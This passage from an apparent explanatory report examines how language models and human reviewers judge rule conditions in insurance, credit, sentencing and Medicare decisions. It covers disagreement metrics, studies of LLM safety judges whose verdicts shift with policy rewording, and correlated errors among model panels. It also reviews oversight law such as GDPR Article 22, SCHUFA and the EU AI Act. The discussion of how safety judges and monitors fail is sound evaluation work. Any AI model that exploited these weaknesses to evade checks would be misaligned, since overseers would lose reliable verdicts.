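The total is an upper bound if the conditions are independent and both readers answer "true" equally often for each condition. If we replace the first reader's answers with the second reader's, one condition at a time, the final outcome can differ from the original only if it changed at some step, and each step changes it with probability d × p. The total is slightly too high because an outcome can change at one step and change back at another. One reader might think that the notice was prompt and the excuse poor, while the other thinks that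 the notice was late and the excuse good. They disagree on both conditions, but both pay. The exact figure for the travel rule is 15.8%.

The same two readers agree on 90% of the condition values. An insurer that reported only that figure would give little idea that nearly one outcome in six depends on who reads the file.

### When conditions are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption. A claims handler has little reason to think hard about an excuse when the notice was prompt, so the readers may differ about D only when they agree that the notice was late, which is when the excuse can matter. If the overall disagreement rate for D is still 20%, and the illness was sudden in 70% of these claims, D contributes 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% instead of 5.6%. The estimate rises to 25.5%, and D accounts for more than half of it. The insurer should therefore work on excuses first, although neither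 d nor p has changed for any condition.

Correlation can also make the estimate too high, if readers mostly disagree about conditions in claims that fail for another reason. Without independence, the only guaranteed upper limit is the sum of the disagreement rates, here 40%, because two readers can reach different outcomes only if they disagree on at least one condition.

The other assumption fails when one reader is strict and another is lenient, like two of the specialists in the catheter audit. Suppose that, under a rule, a claim is paid if C or D is true, and that one reader always accepts both conditions while another always rejects both. Their outcomes differ in every claim. But in the lenient reader's log neither condition is ever pivotal, since the other one would still lead to payment, so the estimate from that log is zero.

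An insurer with complete sets of answers from two readers can avoid these problems by running both sets through the engine and counting the outcomes that differ. It can then swap the answers to one condition at a time, as Çetin and Danış did, to find which conditions cause the differences. Pivotal rates are still useful because they don't require a second reader. Software can reverse each value in every logged claim overnight and list the conditions that a second reader should check.

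Tests of models on real tasks show why both rates matter. *InsClaimBench* (2026), which tests six models on insurance claims, found that the stage with the most errors was not necessarily the one whose errors were associated with wrong final results. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. In a tax example from *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a small model misread gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and this $200 error became a difference of $1,956 after the solver applied the tax rules.

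### Five models and 56 rules

With more than two readers, a researcher needs a measure of how evenly their answers split. He and colleagues used entropy for this in their study of how models interpret rules. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, and asked five openly available models whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with each one. If q is the share of models that give a particular answer, the entropy is

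H = −Σ q log₂ q

When three models answer yes and two answer no, the entropy of their answers is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4), or 0.97 bits. A split of four to one gives 0.72 bits, and a unanimous answer gives 0.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. The most disputed rule was that a reply must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The models disagreed about it in 94% of scenarios, with an average entropy of 0.81. Five yes-or-no answers can produce only the three entropies above, so the models must have split three to two in about 53% of scenarios and four to one in about 41%. Two models picked at random would therefore disagree 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each answered by tossing a coin. Even on one of the least disputed rules, about respecting freedom of thought and religion, the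 models disagreed in 21% of scenarios.

Some of this disagreement is probably about whether the rule applied. For example, a reply containing a recipe has no bearing on a right to equality, but the models could only output yes or no. The models are also old and fairly small, so there may be less disagreement among current ones.

He and colleagues then gave all five models the same interpretive instruction. They wrote twelve, based on principles that American courts use to read statutes. The narrow instruction tells the model to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and the broad one tells it to serve the rule's purpose. The others are more specific, for instance that a rule which lists certain things excludes whatever it leaves out. They tested the instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 scenarios. The average entropies were:

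| The reply must ... | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

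Most instructions reduced disagreement, but much remained, and no instruction worked best for every rule. The broad instruction slightly increased disagreement about human control. Without any instruction, all five models tended to choose the broad reading when the broad and narrow readings led to opposite answers, although this tendency varied by rule.

The equality rule also shows how much a test's result depends on which readers it compares. When He and colleagues gave a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, the different instructions, its answers about this rule hardly changed, and the entropy was only 0.029, the lowest of any rule. A developer who tested that model alone would have concluded that the rule was exceptionally clear.

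### Rewriting the rules

The other remedy was to reword the rules. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-32B's answers under the twelve instructions. In one version, they prompted the smaller model repeatedly and picked the best candidate each time. In another, they trained it with a reward for consistent answers and small edits.

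The entropies fell sharply on 5,000 new scenarios:

| Original rule: the reply must ... | Before | Selected rewrite: the reply must ... | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain content that violates it | 0.051 |
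| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning. For every rewrite in the table, most of them thought it had not. The prompted method failed this check for four of the five rules. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" that promotes positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, so the rewrite removed the disagreement by changing what they had to judge.

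The selected rewrites are less absurd, but some may work in a similar way. A recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to oppose something differs from a ban on endorsing it, and that greater consistency does not guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. They also measured the improvement with one model under different instructions. As the equality rule showed, this may not predict whether different models will agree.

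### Repeating, rewording and swapping

An insurer can test its pipeline by varying one thing at a time and seeing which condition values change. Each test gives a separate disagreement rate that can be used as d in the travel calculation.

| Test | What stays the same | What a different answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Everything | Random variation in the model |
| Reword the question | The case and the meaning of the rule | Dependence on the drafter's phrasing |
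| Reword the case | The facts | Dependence on how the claimant writes |
| Change an irrelevant attribute | Everything the rule makes relevant | Improper influence, such as the cost of treatment |
| Swap the model | The case and the question | Dependence on the choice of reader |

Repetition should come first because it shows how much change to expect when nothing has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were safe under a written policy. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed, and then calculated:

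excess changes = verdicts changed by the rewrite − verdicts changed by a plain repeat

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after a rewrite of the policy, but it changed 6.8% when the researchers repeated the run with no rewrite. Averaged over the rewrites, the excess was 1.1 percentage points and not statistically significant. The problem was more serious for DeepSeek-V3.2, which changed 9.1% of its verdicts beyond the normal variation when the researchers moved the exceptions to the front of the policy without changing their content.

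As a control, Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Without this control, a model that ignored the policy would look perfectly stable. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6-sol, responded to the lenient policy and had no excess changes under the equivalent rewrites.

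Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested the effect of rewording, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as a requirement and its double negative. Six low-cost models applied both versions to conversations in which a helper supports a person in distress. Whether the wording was in Korean or English, the models gave different verdicts on the two versions in 11% to 15% of cases. The two verdicts can't both be right, so even without correct labels, a 14% rate of disagreement shows that at least 7% of all the answers are wrong.

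In one example, the rule was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The model correctly observed that the counsellor had summarised but decided that this violated the rule. Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible. Their reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict between affirmative and negative versions of a rule in only 3.5% of the constructed Korean cases, and never when the rules were in English. However, it also ran with more reasoning than the other models.

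*Prompting from the bench* (2025) warns of "prompt shopping", in which a user varies a question until a language model gives the desired answer. The paper asked models questions about legal meaning in nine ways. With one Llama model, adding a negation to the question changed the share of "covered" answers by 44 percentage points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an American insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". A judge consulted a language model, which said yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer.

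If researchers rewrite a complaint as if a person from another social group had written it, and the remedy changes, the model may have responded to the group, which should be irrelevant, or to the rewording itself. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) separated these effects by also rewriting complaints in the same persona, changing the order of the options and repeating the scoring. In the one model that returned probabilities, the personas explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model had written the rewrite, incidental wording, option order and noise. Without those controls, an audit could have reported discrimination when the larger problem was arbitrariness.

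Irrelevant details in the rule can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but 6.8% of its verdicts also changed when the test was repeated without changes, so the added details explain only part of its 10.5%.

### Swapping the model

Outcomes varied among Von Cossel's six models even though they all used the same tree. Models show similar disagreements when they apply model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether replies complied with OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%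 and o3 in 35.5%. Any two models agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. o3 found no violation because everything in the reply was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two established theories. The two models disagreed only about what "accuracy" required. The researchers checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from interpretation rather than oversight.

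Disagreement can therefore help drafters find weak rules. Five OpenAI models answered questions that forced them to trade one value against another. All five broke the specification in 0.7% of the scenarios where their answers were most alike, compared with 9.7% of those where their answers differed most, often because two principles conflicted or one was ambiguous. Both figures depend on the majority verdict of the same three judges, who often disagreed with each other.

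Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can change individual results. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 models to classify medical images. The models in each group differed only in the random numbers used to start training the final layer, and statistical tests could not distinguish their accuracy, with two exceptions among 1,000 models. Yet the models in a group did not all give the same answer on 1.2% of images in the most stable group, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds. Two randomly chosen models would differ less often, since these figures include images on which only one of the 50 models differed. Still, some patients' diagnoses depended on a random number, and accuracy scores could not show which patients were affected.

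Lockfisch and colleagues suggest automating only the cases on which the models agree and sending the rest to experts. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, refine this idea by also checking whether small changes to a case would alter the answer. In their experiments, using several models instead of one left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked and sent moderately more cases to experts. Both groups warn that models can agree and still be wrong.

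### Why agreement does not show correctness

Two models that make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how correlation changes this. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors, both will accept the same false claim at this rate:

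e₁e₂ + r √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or 4.2%. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading that activity, mixing families raised shared errors slightly.

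More models don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

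9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, since the 100 people often disagreed with one another.

Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not remove the correlation, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

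An inexpensive check can expose some shared errors without needing correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If two models both accept that an illness was sudden and that it was not, each has made at least one mistake. But models that answer both questions wrong will pass, because their answers don't contradict each other.

In the gallbladder claim, the models on a unanimous panel could all have missed the ten days of discomfort, or they could all have read the file correctly and interpreted "sudden" the same way. The vote would be the same in either case, so a person has to compare the answer with the clinic letter.

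## Human review, appeal and the legal duty to explain

Organisations that use AI for serious decisions usually promise that a person will check its answers, and several laws require such a check. Its value depends on what the person can see, how much time they have and whether they are allowed to change the answer.

### What a reviewer can correct

Suppose the pipeline has refused the gallbladder claim because B is false, and a claims handler has to approve the refusal. The handler's screen shows the rule, the four condition values and the outcome. The handler can confirm that a false B leads to refusal, a step the engine hardly ever gets wrong, and might also notice an outdated version of the policy. But the handler can't tell from the screen whether the illness was sudden, and so has to either overturn the refusal on a hunch or approve the model's answer without having checked it.

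If the screen also shows the line the model relied on, "ten days of mild discomfort", the handler can judge whether that line supports the answer. The handler may well agree that it does, because the screen doesn't show the severe pain on the night of 3 May. To find what the model left out, the handler needs the whole clinic letter. Even the whole letter may fit both readings of "sudden", in which case the handler must know which reading the insurer has adopted or have the authority to choose one.

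Reviewers don't always make good use of what they see. Lumbroso (2026) collects some of the research on this in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. In a 2021 experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 study found the same with language models, but people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A link to the right page of the clinic letter is therefore probably more useful to the handler than a fluent paragraph of the model's reasoning. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces overreliance, though people tend to like such designs less.

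Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a token approval step does not amount to responsible oversight, and that reviewers need information, authority and time. Some of the VA staff who reviewed contracts had only hours to get through hundreds of them.

### A ticked box in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score produced a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. According to Lumbroso, the judge saw a ticked box on the cover sheet reading "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself was further back, in the worksheets. Judges had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the official guidelines, and the state had widened the guidelines so that judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

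Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of a diversion recommendation by comparing defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation probably caused these differences. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

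The judges systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient towards young defendants, whose age raised their scores. This fits a long tradition of treating the young as less blameworthy. Use of the score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 15.

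In the final version of the study, which Lumbroso summarises, judges also gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same risk score. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the guidelines and the judge. It hardly changed when they used an alternative score that included race, to test whether the official one had understated Black defendants' risk. The score itself was a separate source of disparity, since it was 10 percentage points less likely to classify Black defendants as low-risk than White defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence.

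Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool made racial disparities worse statewide, although disparities did grow in the courts that seemed to respond most to its recommendations. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they conclude that judges' systematic departures from the recommendations suggest the judges were pursuing other objectives.

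Leniency towards a 19-year-old has a recognised justification, unlike a longer sentence imposed because of race, but in Virginia's records both appeared as sentences within the guidelines. Researchers could detect the racial pattern only by comparing thousands of cases, and they still could not tell which individual sentences it had affected.

Lumbroso accepts that a duty to give reasons might not have reduced the gap, because people who must justify a decision afterwards can easily find an acceptable reason. A written reason would at least have given an appeal court something to test. New Jersey requires judges who decide civil cases without a jury to give reasons. In *Curtis v. Finneran* (1980), its supreme court reversed an award because the judge "did not set forth how he estimated" the amount. An equivalent duty would require the insurer to explain the finding that the illness was not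 sudden, as well as the refusal that followed from it.

### What an override rate shows

Organisations sometimes cite the share of AI recommendations that their reviewers reject as evidence that the review is real. If reviewers never overrule the model across thousands of difficult cases, something is probably wrong, but the rate is otherwise hard to interpret.

Suppose e is the share of the pipeline's refusals that are wrong, s is the share of those wrong refusals that reviewers overturn, and f is the share of correct refusals that they overturn by mistake. Then:

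override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Three very different reviewers can produce the same rate:

| Reviewer | e | s | f | Override rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Hurried, with a poor model | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Overturns one case in 20 at random | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 19% |

The last column gives the share of all refusals that are wrong and survive review. To tell the three reviewers apart, the insurer needs to estimate s and f separately, using cases whose correct answer it already knows. A reviewer who reads the file should have an s well above f, while one who doesn't will have an s about equal to f. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that does not depend on the content of what is approved. By that standard, the random reviewer is also a rubber stamp, despite overturning 5% of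 refusals.

The calculation also treats every refusal as either right or wrong. In a borderline case such as the gallbladder claim, an override may replace one permitted reading of "sudden" with another. A high override rate could then mean that the handlers are attentive, or that their reading of what the policy covers differs from the one the model applies.

A high rejection rate is not reassuring in itself. Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, so they were clearly not approving them automatically. But they did not have to give reasons, and their discretion produced the racial gap.

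### Agency laundering

When a traveller complains, the insurer might reply that "the system found the illness was not sudden". That reply may be an example of what *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) calls agency laundering, in which people obscure their own moral responsibility by having a technology take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account. One of the paper's examples is risk assessment in sentencing.

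An insurer that automates a decision but defends the reading of "sudden" when asked has delegated work without avoiding responsibility. The charge of avoiding responsibility fits better if the insurer treats the model's answer as final, especially when the insurer chose the model, wrote the question and benefits from the refusals.

A human signature on a decision doesn't necessarily help the person challenging it, because the organisation can redirect the complaint to whoever signed. An insurer can say that a trained handler approved the refusal, and the handler can say that the screen showed "false". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes two things that outsiders need to know about a government decision: the reasoning behind it and the official or institution responsible for it. A signature can identify who is responsible but leave the reasoning as obscure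 as before.

Shifting responsibility to a tool can also lead to more lenient decisions. Virginia used another risk score for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences. After its introduction, incarceration rates and sentence lengths for this group fell overall. Judges had told Stevenson and Doleac that they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, though the study does not prove this. If so, the score helped judges avoid blame for the resulting sentences, even if those sentences were better.

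### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result.

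In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, decided in December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the figure. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation and the bank would not have the information to give one.

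The same reasoning seems to apply to a hybrid pipeline in which a handler routinely accepts the model's value for B. The handler would formally refuse the claim, but the model's finding about suddenness would have determined the outcome. *SCHUFA* concerned a probability calculated by a separate company, so a court might not extend it to a true-or-false answer produced within one insurer. If a court did extend it, the traveller could contest the finding itself. If the handler actually reads the file and decides, Article 22 no longer applies, and the traveller has to rely on the insurance contract and the ordinary courts.

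*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025) concerns what the person is entitled to know. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough, but it may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

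The "actually applied" standard is hard for a pipeline to meet, because a plausible reason that the model produces afterwards might not be the one behind its decision. If the insurer has tested it, a useful explanation for the traveller would be that the model would have found the illness sudden had the clinic letter not mentioned the earlier discomfort. The court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision, but an explanation of how the model used the letter does not determine whether ten days of mild discomfort should count against a claim.

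### Which decisions German authorities may automate

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* (discretion over what action to take) nor *Beurteilungsspielraum* (discretion in judging whether a rule's conditions are met). The second exclusion means, for example, that a pipeline could not mark an examination on its own.

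The exclusion does not cover every vague condition. A condition such as "significant" noise involves no *Beurteilungsspielraum* if a court would decide afresh whether it is met, so section 35a, as worded, allows the assessment to be fully automated if another provision authorises this. This has some logic, since the person affected can have a court reconsider the question in full. However, it protects only people who go to court, and most will not.

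Section 24 of the same Act gives some protection earlier in the process. An authority that uses automated systems must take account of relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would not have established. If the gallbladder claim were for a public benefit, the claimant could use this rule to raise the severe pain on 3 May.

Section 35a has the same weakness as Article 22. It covers only full automation, so it does not apply when an official approves each result. It also binds only public authorities, so it would not apply to a private travel insurer.

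### Logging, oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Three of its articles bear directly on audit trails:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace its operation, identify risks and monitor it after release. It sets detailed minimum contents for certain biometric systems, but for most others it does not require a log of each condition judgment or the evidence behind it.
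- **Article 14** requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. A screen that shows only condition values would arguably fall short, because a handler can't interpret "false" without the file.
- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

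It is hard to see how an organisation could explain the main elements of a decision without mentioning a pivotal condition. But Article 86 creates no appeal, so a person who learns that the system found a condition unmet must use another law to challenge that finding. The travel insurer would probably owe none of these duties, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance and does not mention travel claims.

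Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 12, 14 and 86 were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements in Articles 12 and 14 until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but that article depends on the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which the proposal would also delay. Organisations should therefore check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 dates.

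### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered.

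The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on guidance. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that mainly concerned discrimination standards and left the duty in place.

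Lenders can name a condition in these notices without explaining the judgment behind it. The regulation's sample form lists "temporary or irregular employment" as one reason. A model could assign that reason to a nurse who works regular shifts through an agency, and the nurse would learn which condition had failed. But under the commentary, lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A separate law lets the nurse dispute a factual mistake in a credit report, but neither law obliges the lender to reconsider whether agency work is "irregular".

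### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, launched a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Doctors can ask in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some spinal injections and skin substitutes for wounds. If they don't ask, the claim is reviewed before payment. Private companies do both kinds of review using AI and their own clinicians, and they apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria.

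CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, while the aim is to automate approvals wherever possible. This difference is sensible from the patient's point of view. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the clinician to confirm that the request does not meet the criteria. The company then sends the doctor a letter with a "detailed explanation" and sends the patient a copy.

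A doctor who disagrees has several options:

| Stage | Who decides | What the doctor can do about a disputed criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | The same company | Send further records, as often as necessary |
| Discussion between clinicians | A company clinician with expertise in the condition | Argue that the patient meets the criterion |
| Claim after treatment | A regional Medicare contractor, following the company's decision | Submit the claim and receive a formal denial |
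| Appeal | Medicare's ordinary appeals system | Challenge the denial |

In principle, this is the strongest of these regimes for contesting a condition judgment, because the doctor can discuss the criterion with a clinician who has the records. Formal appeal is harder to use because it becomes available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. Before treatment, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, and many patients could not take that risk.

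Responsibility is also spread among a clinician who confirms the refusal, a company that issues it and a contractor that denies the claim. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the contractor approves or denies a claim based on the company's decision. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, GAO found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. GAO was ruling on a different question, and concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress, but its finding about authority resembles *SCHUFA* in looking beyond the body that formally decides.

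The WISeR companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews avert, which gives them an incentive to refuse. To offset this, CMS audits their decisions, reduces payments for inaccurate ones, and pays nothing for a refusal that is overturned on appeal. The last safeguard works only if people appeal. A 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, cited in a letter about WISeR (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026), found that private Medicare Advantage plans overturned 75% of denials on appeal. That figure covers only the roughly 1% of denials that were appealed, so it doesn't measure how many of the others were wrong. If doctors challenged WISeR refusals as rarely, appeals would put little of the companies' pay at risk.

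Early evidence suggests that the required explanations often did not arrive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages in October. Hanson reports on the letters CMS sent to the companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS had learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In Washington State, doctors had complained to CMS about blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials.

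The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. These letters cover only the first three months, and Hanson notes that they do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. But delays seem to have continued into the spring. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

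Some complaints are about the condition judgments themselves. A wound-care clinician told the HMP Global Learning Network that requests were refused because "conservative care wasn't demonstrated" or because a wound did not meet the criteria, even when the records sent with the request clearly showed otherwise. The clinician suspected automation. In a BBC Science Focus report, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, a patient said that AI had refused a spinal injection three times. CMS's rules would have required a clinician to confirm each refusal, but neither account shows whether one did, or how carefully. A hurried clinician could make the same mistake as the software, or approve the software's mistake.

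Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* lists Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Nevada among the states that now require human review of commercial insurers' adverse coverage decisions and forbid insurers to rely solely on AI. The word "solely" leaves open how much the reviewer must do, as it does in the GDPR.

The wound-care clinician could at least answer the stated reason by citing the chart page that recorded the earlier treatment. A doctor whose letter gives no reason has the same right to resubmit and to speak with a reviewer, but must guess which criterion is in dispute.

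## Designing a record that exposes the judgment

A reviewer can properly question a judgment about whether a condition was met only if the pipeline kept the evidence and definition behind it, along with any doubt about it. These take little effort to store, but it is harder to decide what the pipeline should do when they conflict.

### Model answers as dated observations

In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe thirteen ways of combining a language model with rules, most of them drawn from applications of their rule engine, FrameX. In all thirteen, a model's answer is only an observation. The pipeline stores it with the date, model, prompt and inputs, then applies a rule to determine whether to accept it. The model may output a confidence score, but the rules never use it as evidence.

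Anyone can later replay the run from the stored answers, even if the supplier has since changed the model. But a replay only returns these old answers, so it can't show whether the model would give the same ones again.

For reading documents, they propose a pattern called Model as Sensor. Their example is a service agreement between a provider, Beta GmbH, and a customer, Acme AG:

1. A rule finds an unread document and requests a reading.
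2. The model lists what the document states, with an exact quotation for each statement.
3. Ordinary software searches the document for each quotation and records whether it is there.
4. A rule accepts a statement if the quotation is there and this kind of document can establish the point.
5. Other rules reject the remaining statements and record why.

The agreement also mentions Swiss law. Even if the model quoted that line exactly, the rules would reject it, because in this program a contract can establish only who the customer and the provider are. Similarly, a travel insurer could accept a clinic letter as evidence of when the pain began, but not of whether the policy covered the trip.

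The pipeline also keeps four kinds of failure apart. For "the illness was sudden", each would need a different response:

| Result | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | The model did not answer | Try again later |
| Wrong format | The software can't use the reply | Name the fault and ask again, a limited number of times |
| Unclear | The model read the file but could not decide | Ask a person |
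| Unknown | No accepted fact settles the condition | Ask the clinic |

A true-or-false field would probably record all four as "false" or, worse, as "true". Handschuh and colleagues examined one system in which the software around the rules recorded "yes" when the model was unreachable. The original failure never reached the rules, so the derivation looked normal.

### What a quotation check misses

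Handschuh and colleagues admit that a plausible but wrong value can pass every check in this pattern. Catching it requires a second review, either by a person or by a cross-check against another source.

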